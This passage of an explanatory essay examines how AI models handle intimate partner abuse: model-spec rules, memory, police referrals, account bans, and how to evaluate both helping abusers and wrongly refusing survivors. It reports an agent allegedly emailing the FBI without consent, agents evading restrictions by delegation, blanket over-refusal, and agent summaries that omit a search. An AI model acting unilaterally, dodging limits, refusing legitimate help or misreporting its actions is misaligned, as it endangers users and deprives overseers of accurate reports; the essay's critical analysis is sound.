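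Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version now lets a user explicitly override the rule about side effects. This makes sense for a woman who has reached a safe place and wants to cut off all access at once, because she is accepting a risk to herself. A husband should not be able to waive the rule when the consequences would fall on his wife. Mowshowitz also reports a new note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that isn't allowed to search for a woman's address should not pay an online investigator to do it.

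A model that remembers past conversations could reveal a survivor's private information to a partner who shares the account. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions new guidance on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that a model should use this context without giving away private information. A remembered conversation about violence could make the model more careful, but the model should not mention it unless the user brings up the violence again in the current conversation. A survivor may therefore have to repeat a painful story.

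An agent should not call the police on its own initiative either. In one example in OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside their home. The right answer tells the user to call the emergency services, while a reply announcing that the assistant is contacting the police counts as "overstepping". Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (September 2026) reported one user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission. If an agent did this to a survivor, her abusive husband might find the email in the sent folder or answer the door when the officers arrived.

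### Testing for harmful help and wrongful refusals

A test has to count both helping an abuser and refusing a survivor as failures, because a model that refused every question about partners would never help an abuser but would be useless to survivors. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules in general. A company could add a set about partner abuse, with survivors' and abusers' versions of each of the six requests.

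The results would need to be interpreted carefully. The table compares two hypothetical models, first on 100 requests of each kind and then among 1,000 people, 80 of whom are abusers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers helped, per 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Survivors wrongly refused, per 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Abusers helped, out of 80 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Survivors wrongly refused, out of 920 | 276 | 46 |

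Choosing Model B would give 230 more survivors an answer and help about three more abusers. That would be a good tradeoff if people were asking how to check their own phones, but a terrible one if they were asking for home addresses. The company should therefore report results separately for each type of request instead of combining them into one score.

An evaluation should also grade partial help as its own category. An answer that withholds an address and offers only a hotline number is safe, but it gives nothing new to a survivor who has already called the hotline. People with casework experience could judge whether each answer gives her a practical next step. For agents, they would have to check what the agent did in the accounts, because its written summary might leave out a search.

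A small test can't show that a dangerous failure is rare. If a model refuses all 100 requests to find an ex, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. It would have to refuse about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

### Account bans and reports to the police

Even a model that refuses an abuser every time can't stop him from going elsewhere or acting on his own. The company has access to more information than the model has in a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems search for signs of violence or other misuse, and trained staff review what the systems flag, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. If staff find a serious violation, OpenAI can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.

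OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never state the target, method and time. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, reports that OpenAI does not refer cases involving only self-harm to the police.

The best-documented referral involving an ex-partner concerns Darren Zhou, a Florida man who described plans to kill his former girlfriend. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report of 14 August, the woman had ended their six-month relationship by phone because she feared how he would react in person. He kept contacting her through app-generated phone numbers. Federal agents gave the sheriff's office his messages to ChatGPT, but not the replies. An officer who read them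 saw signs of rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. The police then visited her to check she was safe.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Zhou's lawyer later said Zhou owned none of the guns he had mentioned. OpenAI could not have known whether he was armed, and waiting to find out would have been reckless. But he had begun writing about the break-up in March, so his ex-girlfriend may have been in danger for weeks before anyone who could protect her knew of the plan.

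Küstür (2026), in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu*, reports a second case, from September. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and police in Brazil then arrested a man who had talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son.

Anthropic's Usage Policy allows the company to warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Child sexual abuse is the only matter the policy commits Anthropic to report to the authorities. Tech Jack Solutions says that a separate privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lets Anthropic share data from consumer accounts with the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order.

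### What monitoring may cost survivors

Survivors also write about violence in ways that an automated system could flag. A woman may paste in her husband's threats word for word to ask whether they are serious, or type that she wishes he were dead. A reviewer who sees only part of the conversation might misread either message. OpenAI's stated rules give some protection against this, since its staff are supposed to consider the context and call the police only about an imminent and credible risk.

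Misjudging a case may cause harm worse than embarrassment. Officers who arrive to ask a woman about her messages could reveal to her husband that she has been discussing him, and they might also mistake her for the main aggressor.

Some survivors will say less because they know staff may read their chats. 虎嗅网 raises the same concern about people with violent thoughts, who may hide them instead of getting help, and draws a comparison with therapists. In the Tarasoff case, a patient told a California therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. However, a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before alerting anyone.

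According to 虎嗅网, the US Stored Communications Act lets a platform voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency, but sets no specific safety standards for deciding when to do so. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how many reports to the police are mistaken. Companies could publish how many accounts they refer to the police, how many referrals involve a partner or ex-partner, and how many of the people they reported turned out to be the ones in danger.

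AI companies could also make referrals to the police safer. When OpenAI reports a threat, it could ask the police to speak to the threatened person alone, and not through a phone that the suspect pays for. People who are not customers should be able to report that an abuser is using a company's model against them, and should get an answer. The woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 says that she reported her ex-boyfriend and that the company did not restrict his account.

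Account bans need a safeguard as well. A survivor may have kept her only dated notes about the abuse in a chatbot, on an account that her husband also uses. If he breaks the rules and the company bans the account, she could lose the notes. The company could preserve the chats for a fixed period and let her request a copy, but it would first have to check that the request came from her and not her husband.
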